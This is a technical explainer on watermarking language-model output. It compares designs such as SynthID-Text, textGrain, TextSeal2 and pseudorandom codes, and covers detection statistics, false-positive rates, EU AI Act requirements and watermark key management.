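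The watermark has two versions. One uses the exponential rule. The other uses the inverse transform, and each entry in its key contains a number between 0 and 1 and a random ordering of the vocabulary. Suppose the number is 0.62 and the order is "dull", "grey", "overcast". If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, "dull" covers the range from 0 to 0.2, "grey" from 0.2 to 0.7, and "overcast" from 0.7 to 1, so 0.62 selects "grey". A high number tends to select a token late in the order. The detector can check for this tendency by comparing each number with the token's place in the order, without knowing the probabilities.

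The detector has no record of where in the list the response began, so it tries every starting point. It can also allow for inserted or deleted tokens, as a spelling checker does when it matches a mistyped word. A longer list makes the search slower and increases the chance that ordinary text will match by accident.

Entries repeat only if the response is longer than the list, so up to that length the whole response keeps its original probabilities. The number of starting points limits the variety between responses. With 1,000 entries, a prompt has at most 1,000 possible answers, and two requests with that prompt have a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting at the same place and producing identical text.

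### SynthID-Text's tournament

Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. The sampler draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and uses the key to choose one. Each candidate is drawn separately, so the same token can appear more than once. Google uses the method in its Gemini models.

A tournament with two layers needs four candidates. For each layer, the key and the window give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking bit. Suppose the first-layer bits are 0 for "grey", 1 for "overcast" and 1 for "dull", and the second-layer bits are 1, 1 and 0 in the same order. The sampler draws "grey", "overcast", "dull" and "grey" again as candidates.

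In the first layer, "overcast" beats "grey" 1 to 0, and "dull" beats the other "grey" by the same score. In the second, "overcast" beats "dull" 1 to 0 and becomes the next token. When two candidates have the same bit, the sampler picks one at random. Winners have more 1s than chance would give, and the detector checks for this surplus.

A tournament with 30 layers would need 2^30 candidates, or more than a billion, but the software doesn't have to draw them. The effect of one layer on each token's probability has a simple formula:

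p′(v) = p(v)·(1 + g(v) − G)

Here g(v) is the token's bit and G is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. The software applies the formula once per layer and draws from the result. For the bits above, this gives:

| Token | Model's probability | First bit | After layer 1 | Second bit | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.325 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.585 |
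| dull | 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.090 |

The formula also shows that the design is distortion-free for a single token. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so g(v) and G both average one half and cancel, leaving an average probability of p(v). This holds for matches between two candidates, but larger matches, which leave a stronger watermark, change the average probabilities.

Li and colleagues correctly class SynthID-Text as a method that changes the pick, but it is also correct to describe it as changing the probabilities, as the table does. Text quality depends more on the probabilities averaged over keys than on the stage at which the method uses the key.

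The tournament leaves some of the draw to chance. In this example, 1.29 of the original 1.49 bits of entropy remain, so repeated requests can still produce different words. More layers give the key more influence and reduce the variety.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude's watermark

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The key and "a few words that come before" influence the choice among words the model was already likely to use. The company compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows the digits can recognise them afterwards.

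The analogy fits Aaronson's rule better than it fits a tournament, where the candidates are still drawn with fresh random numbers and the key only determines which one wins. The announcement also says the watermark "isn't applied" where only one answer is right, such as after "2 + 2 =". The tournament needs no special rule for this, because if "4" has nearly all the probability, nearly every candidate is "4" and the key usually makes no difference. This also explains why Anthropic expects a weaker mark in code and in text that Claude has only proofread.

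The August 2026 announcement omits several details that an auditor would want, including the window length, the number of layers and how repeated windows are treated. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* explains the method with a four-word window, but Anthropic doesn't give that figure. Anthropic says the watermark changes only the source of randomness, which suggests a distortion-free version but doesn't settle whether the guarantee covers whole responses. Anthropic promises more detailed technical guidance in its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

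### Restoring variety to the exponential rule

Several recent designs keep Aaronson's rule but add enough fresh randomness for repeated answers to differ. TextSeal, the predecessor of TextSeal2, chooses between two keys by coin flip at each token. The detector has no record of the coin flips, so it averages the scores from both keys, although only one carries signal at each token. Sander and colleagues calculate that this halves the signal but reduces the random variation only by a factor of √2, which makes the mark harder to distinguish from chance.

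AutoMark has one key and blends its numbers with fresh noise:

R̃(v) = Φ(ρ·Φ⁻¹(R(v)) + √(1 − ρ²)·η(v))

Φ⁻¹ turns the keyed number into a value on the bell curve, η(v) is a fresh random value from the same curve, and Φ turns the mixture of the two back into a number between 0 and 1. ρ controls how much of the mixture comes from the key. At ρ = 1 this is Aaronson's rule, and at ρ = 0 the key has no influence. For example, with ρ = 0.95 and a fresh value of −1, the keyed number 0.70 becomes 0.57. The resulting numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every ρ, so the rule still picks each token with the right probability.

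TextSeal2 applies the same blend to two keys. It adds their bell-curve values and divides the sum by √2, which gives a single value with the usual spread. The detector can compute this value exactly, so TextSeal2 avoids the loss that the coin flip caused.

In Mistral's design, the provider has several sets of keys, called keyrings, and the sampler secretly picks one at random for each response. Two requests with the same prompt therefore usually get different keyrings and different numbers. Mistral can also add AutoMark's blend for more variety, but this makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect.

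### How textGrain calibrates to entropy

OpenAI introduced its text watermark, textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* in October 2026. It explicitly limits how much of each draw the key can determine. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) explain the mathematics in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*.

The sampler uses the key and the window to divide the vocabulary into B blocks, then adds up the probabilities in each block. It also uses the key to fill a table of B rows and m columns with random-looking values G(b, j). It then spreads the model's probability over a second table of the same size, π. Each row of π must add up to its block's probability, and each column to 1/m.

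Within these limits, the sampler puts as much probability as it can into the cells with high keyed values. In symbols, it maximises the sum of π(b, j)·G(b, j) subject to

D(π ‖ P × 1/m) ≤ β·H

H is the entropy of the next token, and β, the entropy budget, is a fraction between 0 and 1. The left side compares π with a table that has block probabilities P and in which blocks and columns are independent. It measures how many bits of information the column gives about the block, which is how much randomness the watermark removes from the draw. The key selects one column J, with each column equally likely, and the sampler picks block b with probability m·π(b, J). It then picks a token within that block in proportion to the model's original probabilities.

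For a small example, let "grey" form one block and "overcast" and "dull" the other, so each block has a probability of 0.5. With two columns and no watermark, every cell would contain 0.25. If the keyed values favour the top left and bottom right, the sampler might arrive at this table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1: grey | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Block 2: overcast, dull | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
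| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the key selects column 2, "grey" has a probability of 0.30, "overcast" 0.42 and "dull" 0.28. Column 1 shifts the probabilities in the opposite direction, and the average over both columns is the model's original distribution. The shift removes 0.12 of the 1.49 bits of entropy available, or 8%, so it is the largest shift that a budget of β = 0.08 allows.

The limit varies with the entropy of the text. At a step with 0.1 bits of entropy, the same budget lets the watermark remove only 0.008 bits, and at a step with no entropy the watermark has no effect. Aaronson's rule, by comparison, removes all the entropy of every draw.

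The budget also limits the strength of the mark. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free watermark can gain more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. textGrain is subject to this trade-off too, but it lets the provider set it in units that mean the same thing for every prompt. Li told 樊 that earlier designs could also preserve some randomness, but their strength settings didn't show directly how much was lost. Li also warned that a budget tuned on English must be retuned for Chinese, because the languages differ in vocabulary and statistics.

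textGrain's use of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities between places at the best total value, has a precedent in Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, who designed distortion-free watermarks for low-entropy text such as code. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee found a weakness in textGrain's version. With a fixed number of columns, heavy editing hides the mark sooner than it would with Aaronson's rule. They trace this to the columns and not to the budget, because they could construct another design that removes the same entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not.

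### Undetectable watermarks

A distortion-free watermark preserves the model's output probabilities only on average over keys, but users see many outputs from the same key. Anyone who sends the same prompt twice to a model that uses Aaronson's rule will notice that the answers are identical. Detecting a more random design takes more queries. If the key raises the probability of "warm" from 50% to 70% after a certain prompt, a user who knows the original probability can detect the difference by sending that prompt a few hundred times.

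In 2023, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir defined a stricter property, undetectability, that rules this out. A watermark is undetectable if no practical algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if it chooses its own prompts and sends as many as it has time for. This is a much stronger requirement than Anthropic's statement that readers can't detect its pattern.

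Their construction avoids using the same random numbers twice. It represents each token as a string of bits and draws one bit at a time. At first, it uses fresh random numbers and keeps a running total of how surprising the bits are, adding log₂(1/p) for a bit with probability p. When the total reaches a threshold, say 128 bits, the text so far is almost certainly unique. From then on, the sampler feeds the key, this opening passage and the position of each bit into the pseudorandom function. It sets the bit to 1 if the result is below the probability of a 1, and to 0 otherwise. The detector has no record of where the opening passage ended, so it tries every possible endpoint.

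Two responses to the same prompt have different openings and therefore unrelated numbers, so they vary as much as they would without a watermark. The opening itself is unmarked. At the example's 1.49 bits per token, reaching 128 bits takes about 86 tokens, and predictable text needs far more. Christ and colleagues proved that some such limit is unavoidable. If the model always gives the same answer to a question, any change to that answer would reveal the watermark.

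The basic version is also fragile, because changing one word in the opening gives the detector the wrong input for everything that follows. Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, describe the broader aim of this research as a mark that is both provably undetectable and hard to remove by editing, inserting or deleting tokens.

### How pseudorandom codes tolerate edits

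An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a receiver can recover the message even if some bits change. Ordinary codes have obvious patterns, but in 2024 Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes, whose codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key.

The structure can consist of secret checks. For example, bits 2, 5 and 9 of every codeword might add up to an even number. A random string passes such a check half the time. If editing flips 10% of the bits, a codeword still passes a three-bit check 76% of the time, and over hundreds of checks the difference from 50% is easy to detect. An outsider would have to find the right sets of positions among an enormous number of possibilities, in data that also contains deliberate errors. The proof assumes that no practical algorithm can solve this kind of problem.

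To place a codeword in a text, the sampler again works bit by bit and follows the codeword as closely as the model's probabilities allow. If the model gives the next bit a probability p of being 1, and m is the smaller of p and 1 − p, the sampler changes that probability to p + m when the codeword has a 1 and to p − m when it has a 0. These two values average p, so the text keeps its original distribution.

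Suppose the code for "grey" is 00, for "overcast" 01 and for "dull" 10, and the next two bits of the codeword are 0 and 1. The first bit of the word's code would normally be 1 with probability 0.2, but the codeword's 0 reduces this to zero. The second bit would then normally be 1 with probability 0.375, but the codeword's 1 doubles this to 0.75. "Overcast" therefore has a 75% chance with these codeword bits. Averaged over the four equally likely pairs of codeword bits, its chance is 30% again.

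When the next token is predictable, the model's probabilities determine it instead of the codeword, which leaves errors in the codeword. Later edits to the text add more errors. The code tolerates both kinds up to a limit, so the detector no longer needs the opening passage to be intact. But the text has to be long and varied enough to hold a codeword, which makes short answers and factual ones difficult to mark.

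### Costs in quality, variety and speed

| Design | Text quality | Variety between repeated answers | Extra work during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Favours weaker candidates, more so with a larger δ | Mostly kept | One addition per green token |
| Aaronson's rule | Unchanged at each step; repeated windows distort the whole | None for an identical prompt | One keyed number per candidate |
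| Stored sequence | Unchanged for responses shorter than the list | One answer per starting point | Little; the detector's search is slower |
| SynthID-Text | Unchanged at each step with two-way matches | Partly kept, less with more layers | One pass over the candidates per layer |
| AutoMark's blend, TextSeal2 | Unchanged | Set by ρ | One fresh value per candidate |
| textGrain | Unchanged on average | Set by β | An optimisation at every token |
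| Undetectable designs | Unchanged | Fully kept | A computation for every bit |

The entries on quality follow from the mathematics, and most measurements of deployed systems agree with them, though the results cited here all come from companies testing methods they wanted to use. Anthropic reports that Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference either. 樊 reports that OpenAI found no meaningful loss on several benchmarks when it applied textGrain to its Astra model. Mistral found no significant difference for its own design.

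Carmona and colleagues got a less favourable result with the released version of SynthID-Text. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model, it raised perplexity, measured by a separate model, by 15.1, compared with about 4.9 for the green list. A distortion-free sampler with the same filters should not raise perplexity on average, so the released code or its settings are a more likely cause than the tournament. The version that Anthropic uses isn't public and may behave differently. An operator who installs a watermark should compare marked and unmarked output from the actual system, including long responses and code, where repeated windows are common.

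More variety in a model's answers makes a watermark harder to detect, so a fair comparison must hold one constant. Sander and colleagues did this with 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At equal variety, the detectors found 91% of answers watermarked with TextSeal2 or AutoMark, 89% with SynthID-Text or textGrain, and 81% with TextSeal. Most of these gaps are within the margin of error. In Mistral's tests, its own design did better than SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tested, but OpenAI published no figures for the comparison. Each company's method did at least as well as its rivals in the company's own test, which is a reason not to choose between methods based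 on small differences in these scores.

How much a watermark slows generation depends heavily on the implementation. Anthropic describes the delay from its watermark as negligible. Carmona and colleagues found that the released SynthID-Text slowed generation by 24%, but they tested it on a model so small that a fixed amount of extra work takes up a large share of the time. textGrain's optimisation has to run after the model produces its probabilities and finish before the next step can start. Sander and colleagues measured a delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds per token, or 0.2 to 0.4 in a minimal version. TextSeal2 added no measurable delay.

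The differences between watermark designs are much clearer under speculative decoding. When the large model rejects a drafted token, the sampler must draw a replacement from a corrected distribution. Reusing the same keyed numbers for that draw would distort the text, so many systems use fresh numbers or a second key, which weakens the watermark. In experiments by Sander and colleagues, replacements made up about a third of the text.

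With speculative decoding switched on, detection at the same settings fell to 50% for SynthID-Text, 60% for AutoMark and 67% for textGrain. OpenAI's procedure for textGrain raised its rate to 84%, but the large model then accepted fewer drafts, so each round produced 5% fewer tokens. TextSeal2 reached 89% without slowing the rounds. It chooses the replacement for a rejected draft by running a second race on the leftovers of the first, which are as good as new random numbers but which the key holder can still recompute. Results from ordinary generation can greatly overstate how much watermarked text the detector will identify, so an operator who uses speculative decoding should test the watermark with it switched on.

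## Setting the detection threshold and reading a result

A watermark detector performs a statistical test. It measures how well the tokens agree with the key, then calculates the p-value, the probability that text written without the key would agree at least as well by chance. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, the detector reports a watermark. The threshold sets the false-positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts that the detector wrongly flags. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a detector that flags every text with a p-value below 0.01 and so has a false-positive rate of 1%.

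### Counting green tokens

In text written without the key, each token has a probability γ of being on the green list. A text of T tokens should therefore contain about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The detector counts the green tokens, g, and calculates how many standard deviations the count is above the expected number:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text of 200 tokens contains 124 green ones and γ is 0.5. Unmarked text of that length would contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z is 24/7.07, or about 3.4. The probability that unmarked text would score this high is about 0.0003 using the bell curve and 0.0004 using an exact calculation. The text exceeds the thresholds for false-positive rates of 1% (z of 2.33, or 117 green tokens) and 0.1% (z of 3.09, or 122 green tokens).

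The formula assumes that human writing contains the expected share of green tokens, γ. If the green list never changed and happened to include "the" and "of", ordinary English would contain more than that. Carmona and colleagues therefore replace γ with the share of green tokens in human text. The two shares are nearly equal when the list changes with the window.

### Adding up scores under the exponential rule

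For Aaronson's rule, the detector adds up the token scores described earlier, where R is each token's keyed random number:

S = −Σ ln(1 − R)

In unmarked text, the total for T tokens follows a Gamma distribution with mean T and standard deviation √T. The p-value is the probability that a draw from this distribution exceeds the observed total S.

In watermarked text, the expected score depends on how likely the token was. It is 1 for a token that was certain to be chosen, 1.5 for one with probability 0.5, and 2.28 for one with probability 0.2. If every token had the same choices as "grey", "overcast" and "dull" in the earlier example, the average would be 1.78. Twenty such tokens would total about 35.7, compared with 20 for unmarked text. About one in 600 unmarked texts of that length would score that high by chance. The bell curve would give one in 4,500, because it underestimates how often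 short texts get high totals. A detector for short texts should therefore use the Gamma distribution itself.

textGrain's detector uses the same sum. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee explain that it looks up the keyed value for each token's block and the selected column, converts that value to a number between 0 and 1, and scores it in the same way. The Gamma threshold therefore applies here too.

A provider can also set the threshold by running the detector on text known to be unmarked. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) did this for SynthID-Text, setting a separate threshold for each text length. The method needs a large sample when the target false-positive rate is low. At a rate of 0.1%, a thousand texts should produce only one false positive, which is too few to measure the rate accurately. Similarly, Stanford CRFM's online demonstration estimates the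 p-value from just 100 random comparisons, so it can't distinguish a 1-in-100 result from a 1-in-10,000 one.

### Repeated phrases and repeated tests

These calculations treat every token as separate evidence. Repetition breaks that assumption, because the same window and token always produce the same keyed number.

Suppose a person writes a song that repeats a 20-token chorus ten times, and 13 of the 20 tokens happen to be green. At least 13 of 20 tokens will be green by chance about 13% of the time. But a detector that counts all 200 tokens finds 130 green ones and calculates a z of 4.2, which seems to have a probability of about 1 in 90,000, so it would wrongly flag the song as watermarked.

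The remedy is to count repeated material only once. Sander and colleagues score each combination of window and token once. textGrain's official software scores only the first occurrence of each window, according to Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee. If a window appears twice, followed first by "grey" and later by "overcast", the first method scores both words and the second scores only "grey". Either method reduces the song to about 20 tokens of evidence and a z of 1.3. A detector should report how many tokens it scored, since a long but repetitive text may contain little evidence.

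Removing repeats within a text doesn't help when the same passage appears in many texts. Under a given key, a standard contract clause always gets the same score. If that score happens to be above the threshold, the detector flags every copy. A provider can check for this by running the detector on widely copied material such as software licences and legal boilerplate.

Running several tests on one text also increases the chance of a false positive. Mistral tested versions of its design with up to 64 keyrings. If a detector tried 64 keys separately, each with a 1% false-positive rate, it would flag about 47% of unmarked texts. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. An investigator who tests each paragraph of a document and reports only the highest score needs the same correction.

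### Why predictable text needs to be longer

The watermark can leave evidence only where more than one token was possible. The table shows how entropy affects Aaronson's rule, for texts in which the next-token probabilities are the same at every position. The last column gives the approximate text length at which the detector finds half of the watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Probabilities at each step | Entropy per token | Average score if watermarked | Tokens needed |
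|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 1.49 bits | 1.78 | 22 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 1.26 | 170 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 1.05 | 4,200 |

Between the first row and the last, the entropy falls by a factor of 18, but the required length grows by a factor of about 190. The watermark's contribution to the total score grows in proportion to the length, while the random variation grows with the square root of the length, so a detector needs about four times as many tokens if the excess score per token is half as large. Designs that leave part of the draw to fresh randomness need longer texts than those in the table.

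Some of this length is due to the detector. A 1-in-1,000 result typically takes about 10 bits of evidence. The entropy limit that Sander and colleagues proved puts the minimum for the last row at about 120 tokens, far below 4,200. The plain sum is inefficient because it gives thousands of nearly certain tokens the same weight as the few that involved a real choice.

Several detectors therefore weight the tokens. TextSeal's detector can use a second language model to estimate the entropy at each position and give predictable tokens less weight, as Sander and colleagues explain. Mistral's detector weights tokens by probability and calculates a p-value designed never to overstate the evidence. It found more watermarked texts than TextSeal's detector did on the same TextSeal outputs.

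Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose another approach for textGrain, which counts how many tokens exceed each of several cut-offs. They prove that, as texts get longer, it misses fewer of them than the plain sum does, while keeping the false-positive rate below the chosen limit. The proof assumes new random numbers at every scored position, so it doesn't yet cover text with repeated windows.

### Detection rates in published tests

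Watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages. According to OpenAI's figures for textGrain, which Rijo reports, at a target false-positive rate of 1% the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. OpenAI described the rates for mathematics as "substantially lower".

Nemecek and colleagues got much lower rates for SynthID-Text. They generated answers to 500 open-ended questions with two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the distortion-free version of the watermark. The table compares their results with those of three companies.

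| Test | Watermark | False-positive rate | Texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as reported by Rijo | textGrain, psychology text | 1% | About 80% at 200 tokens, 95% at 400 |
| Nemecek and colleagues | SynthID-Text, answers to open questions | 1% | 39% at 200 tokens, 56–59% at 400 |
| Sander and colleagues | SynthID-Text and textGrain, general explanations | 0.1% | 89% for each at 200 tokens |
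| Mistral | Its own design | 0.1% | 91–95% at 256 tokens |

For SynthID-Text, Sander and colleagues detected more than twice as many texts as Nemecek and colleagues did at the same length, even though they set a threshold ten times stricter. They used a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, at a temperature of 1, which may have contributed because a model that is less certain of its next word leaves more room for a watermark. The detector may also matter. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple one that averages the keyed bits, while Google's released software also includes a trained detector. Neither paper isolates the effects of these differences. An operator should therefore measure the detection rate on its own model, with the kinds and lengths of text its users request, rather than rely on another company's test.

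Watermarks are hardest to detect in code. Nemecek and colleagues generated ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems and measured how often the detector scored a watermarked solution higher than an unmarked one. It did so 55% of the time on one model and 57% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the solutions were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Most solutions were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

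A watermark is hard to detect in a short factual answer because the text has few words and the model has little choice among them. A long factual essay may still carry a detectable mark, because the model can choose how to explain the facts.

### How many flagged texts are false positives

A p-value of 0.0003 means that 0.03% of unmarked texts would score at least as high as the one tested. It isn't the probability that a person wrote the text, because the chance that a flagged text is a false positive also depends on how common watermarked texts are among those tested.

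Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are watermarked. The detector finds 90% of watermarked texts and has a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not watermarked | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 990 | 9,010 | 10,000 |

Of the 990 flagged texts, 90 are false positives, or about 9%. If only 100 of the 10,000 texts were watermarked, the same detector would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 99, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

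A stricter threshold usually reduces the share of wrong flags more than a higher detection rate does. With the original 1,000 watermarked texts and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag 9 unwatermarked texts. Even if it found only 80% of the watermarked texts, about 1% of its flags would be wrong. A provider should choose a strict threshold when a flag could lead to an accusation. It can accept a looser one when it only wants to estimate how much of a large collection came from its model.

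These numbers become large for a service that checks millions of texts. Nemecek and colleagues note that OpenAI raised this concern in 2024 when explaining why it had not released a text watermark. They also found that no provider had published its detector's calibration or its error rates across the whole population of texts. Without those figures, an outsider can't repeat the calculation above for a deployed detector.

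Detectors that look for an AI writing style wrongly flag non-native English writers more often because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. Nemecek and colleagues argue that this finding doesn't directly apply to watermark detectors, because they test whether the text agrees with a key. Detection rates may still differ between languages, and no provider has reported separate figures for each language.

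### What a positive result shows

A strong positive result shows that the model probably produced many of the tokens in the text, unless someone forged the mark. It doesn't show who had the ideas, did the research or wrote the first draft. Anthropic says, for example, that if a person writes an essay in French and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every word.

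Results for edited text are harder to interpret. Suppose a person writes a 400-token draft and a model using Aaronson's rule changes 40 tokens, each with the same range of choices as in the "grey" example. The changes add about 31 to the expected total of 400, which is unremarkable when the standard deviation is 20. If the model rewrites 120 tokens, it adds about 94, and the detector will almost certainly flag the text. But a model that wrote all 400 tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at each step, would add about 102. The total score is therefore nearly the same for a human draft with 30% of its tokens replaced as for a fairly predictable text that the model wrote alone.

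Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this." On its help page, it calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" and warns that people may have used Claude only to proofread, summarise or convert a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark for this reason. Light proofreading will often change too little text for the mark to be detected, but the provider can't guarantee that.

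Someone who needs to establish authorship should therefore look for other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a document's editing history. Error rates are also poorly known for text that people and models wrote together. The usual false-positive rate applies to text with no watermark at all, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published measurements for mixed text.

### Why a negative result proves little

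A negative result is informative only if the detector would probably have found a watermark if there were one. In the publisher's example, 10% of all the texts are watermarked, but only 1.1% of the unflagged ones are. That share rises to 6.4% if the detector finds only 39% of watermarked texts, as in the 200-token test of SynthID-Text. Detection in code was close to guessing, so a negative result there would barely change the estimated probability of a watermark.

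The text may also come from a model that didn't add a watermark or used a different key. A detector for Claude can't recognise text from ChatGPT. Rijo reports that when textGrain launched, OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the European Union, and developers using its API had to switch the watermark on. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but it warns that several older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, may not do so reliably when a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. It also says the mark may be missing if a passage is short, heavily edited or mixed into other writing.

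OpenAI describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations" and cautions that good results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use. A detector should therefore not report "written by a person" when it finds no mark. Google's released detector reports "uncertain" for scores between two thresholds, but its "unwatermarked" result applies only to the key tested. A more useful report would give the p-value, the number of tokens scored and the detection rate for similar text of that length, so that readers can tell whether the test was likely to find a mark if there was one.

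## Managing the watermark key and access to the detector

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies that offer AI text generators in the EU to mark the output so that software can recognise it. In practice, this means running a watermark, so the watermark key is now a production secret that a provider must protect and keep usable for years. Anyone with the key can test a text for the watermark, but can also write new text that carries it. A digital signature avoids this by using one key to sign and another to check, but the text watermarks that the large providers have deployed use the same secret for marking and checking.

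### What EU law requires for text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text "in a machine-readable format" and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The article doesn't mention watermarks. The requirement to use them comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted.

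Signing the Code is voluntary, and Anthropic reports around 190 signatories. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are equally adequate, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The Commission describes a transitional period until 2 December 2026 for systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026.

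The Code requires signatories to put an imperceptible watermark in all but very short text. Text of more than 200 tokens needs one, even though detection may be less reliable than in very long text. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the watermark is enough, but a PDF or Word document also needs digitally signed metadata. Signatories may keep logs of their output as an additional check, but not as a replacement for the watermark.

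The law firm Stephenson Harwood's summary, *EU AI Act Update*, says the Commission's guidelines also exempt captions and other short outputs, source code, translations, and standard editing that doesn't change the meaning. Output is also exempt if safeguards such as access controls keep it inside an organisation. The firm adds that these exceptions don't apply to public and consumer-facing AI, so the operator of a general chatbot shouldn't switch off the watermark for translations or code. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover.

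### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed

| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Who can check text for it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's output, using SynthID-Text | No public service that lists text |
| Anthropic | Output from supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex output for eligible users in the EU; other output if an API customer switches the watermark on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

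Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. Claude models launched since 2 August carry it, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones. It also covers Claude models that customers use through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The company marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic accepts applications to use the detector from regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and businesses that must check their own Claude output.

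OpenAI followed on 5 October. Rijo reports that the company planned to introduce the watermark in the EU over several weeks and approve applications to use the detector case by case. The detector indicates only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. OpenAI kept the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

Two days later, Google opened its SynthID Detector portal to anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The portal recognises SynthID marks from several companies, including OpenAI and NVIDIA. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, lists only photos, video and audio as content it can check, while Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, refers more broadly to "online content". An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on the portal for text.

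Claude and Gemini both use versions of SynthID-Text, but Anthropic has its own key, so Google's detector can't identify Claude's text without that key.

### Generating and storing the key

Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement or help page how it stores its key, whether it rotates the key, or what it would do after a leak. According to Rijo, OpenAI has promised more technical detail and plans to open-source its watermarking technology. Outsiders could then examine the algorithm, and the release needn't weaken the watermark as long as the key stays secret.

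The European Commission's Code requires signatories to keep confidential the private keys used to sign metadata, but it has no clause on storing or rotating watermark keys. A provider therefore has to rely on researchers' recommendations and ordinary cryptographic practice.

The company that runs the sampler should normally generate the key. Under the Code, a company that builds a product on another company's model can rely on the model developer's watermark, but it remains responsible for compliance, so it should check that it can use the detector before relying on the watermark. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers needs its own key. It should generate that key with at least 128 bits from the operating system's cryptographic generator, the same minimum as for a sampling seed.

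A watermark key is harder to store than a key that signs a few documents a day, because every inference server needs a usable key in its memory. Under Aaronson's rule, a 400-token response with 50 candidates at each step needs 20,000 keyed numbers, and requesting each one from a separate security device would be far too slow.

A provider can limit the risk by keeping a master key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. The device uses a one-way function to derive a separate working key for each model version from the master key. The inference servers receive only the working key they need. An intruder who steals that key can forge watermarked text for one model version, but can't calculate the master key or the other working keys.

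Developers can't keep a sampling key secret if the model runs on users' machines, because users control the software that contains the key. Users can also replace the sampler and remove the watermark.

### How more keys multiply false positives

Separate keys for different models or customers limit the damage from a leak and can reveal which model produced a text. But when the source of a text is unknown, the detector must try every key, which raises the false-positive rate.

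Suppose each test has a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. If the tests are independent, the chance that an unmarked text matches at least one of K keys is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^K

With 100 keys, this is about 1%. The provider can return the overall rate to 0.01% by making each test 100 times stricter, but the detector then needs more text. The last column gives an estimate of how much more, based on the bell curve and a detector that finds half of the watermarked texts.

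| Keys tested | Overall false-positive rate at 0.01% per key | Rate per key needed for 0.01% overall | Text needed, compared with one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1.6 times |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 100 million | 2.3 times |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | 1 in 10 billion | 2.9 times |

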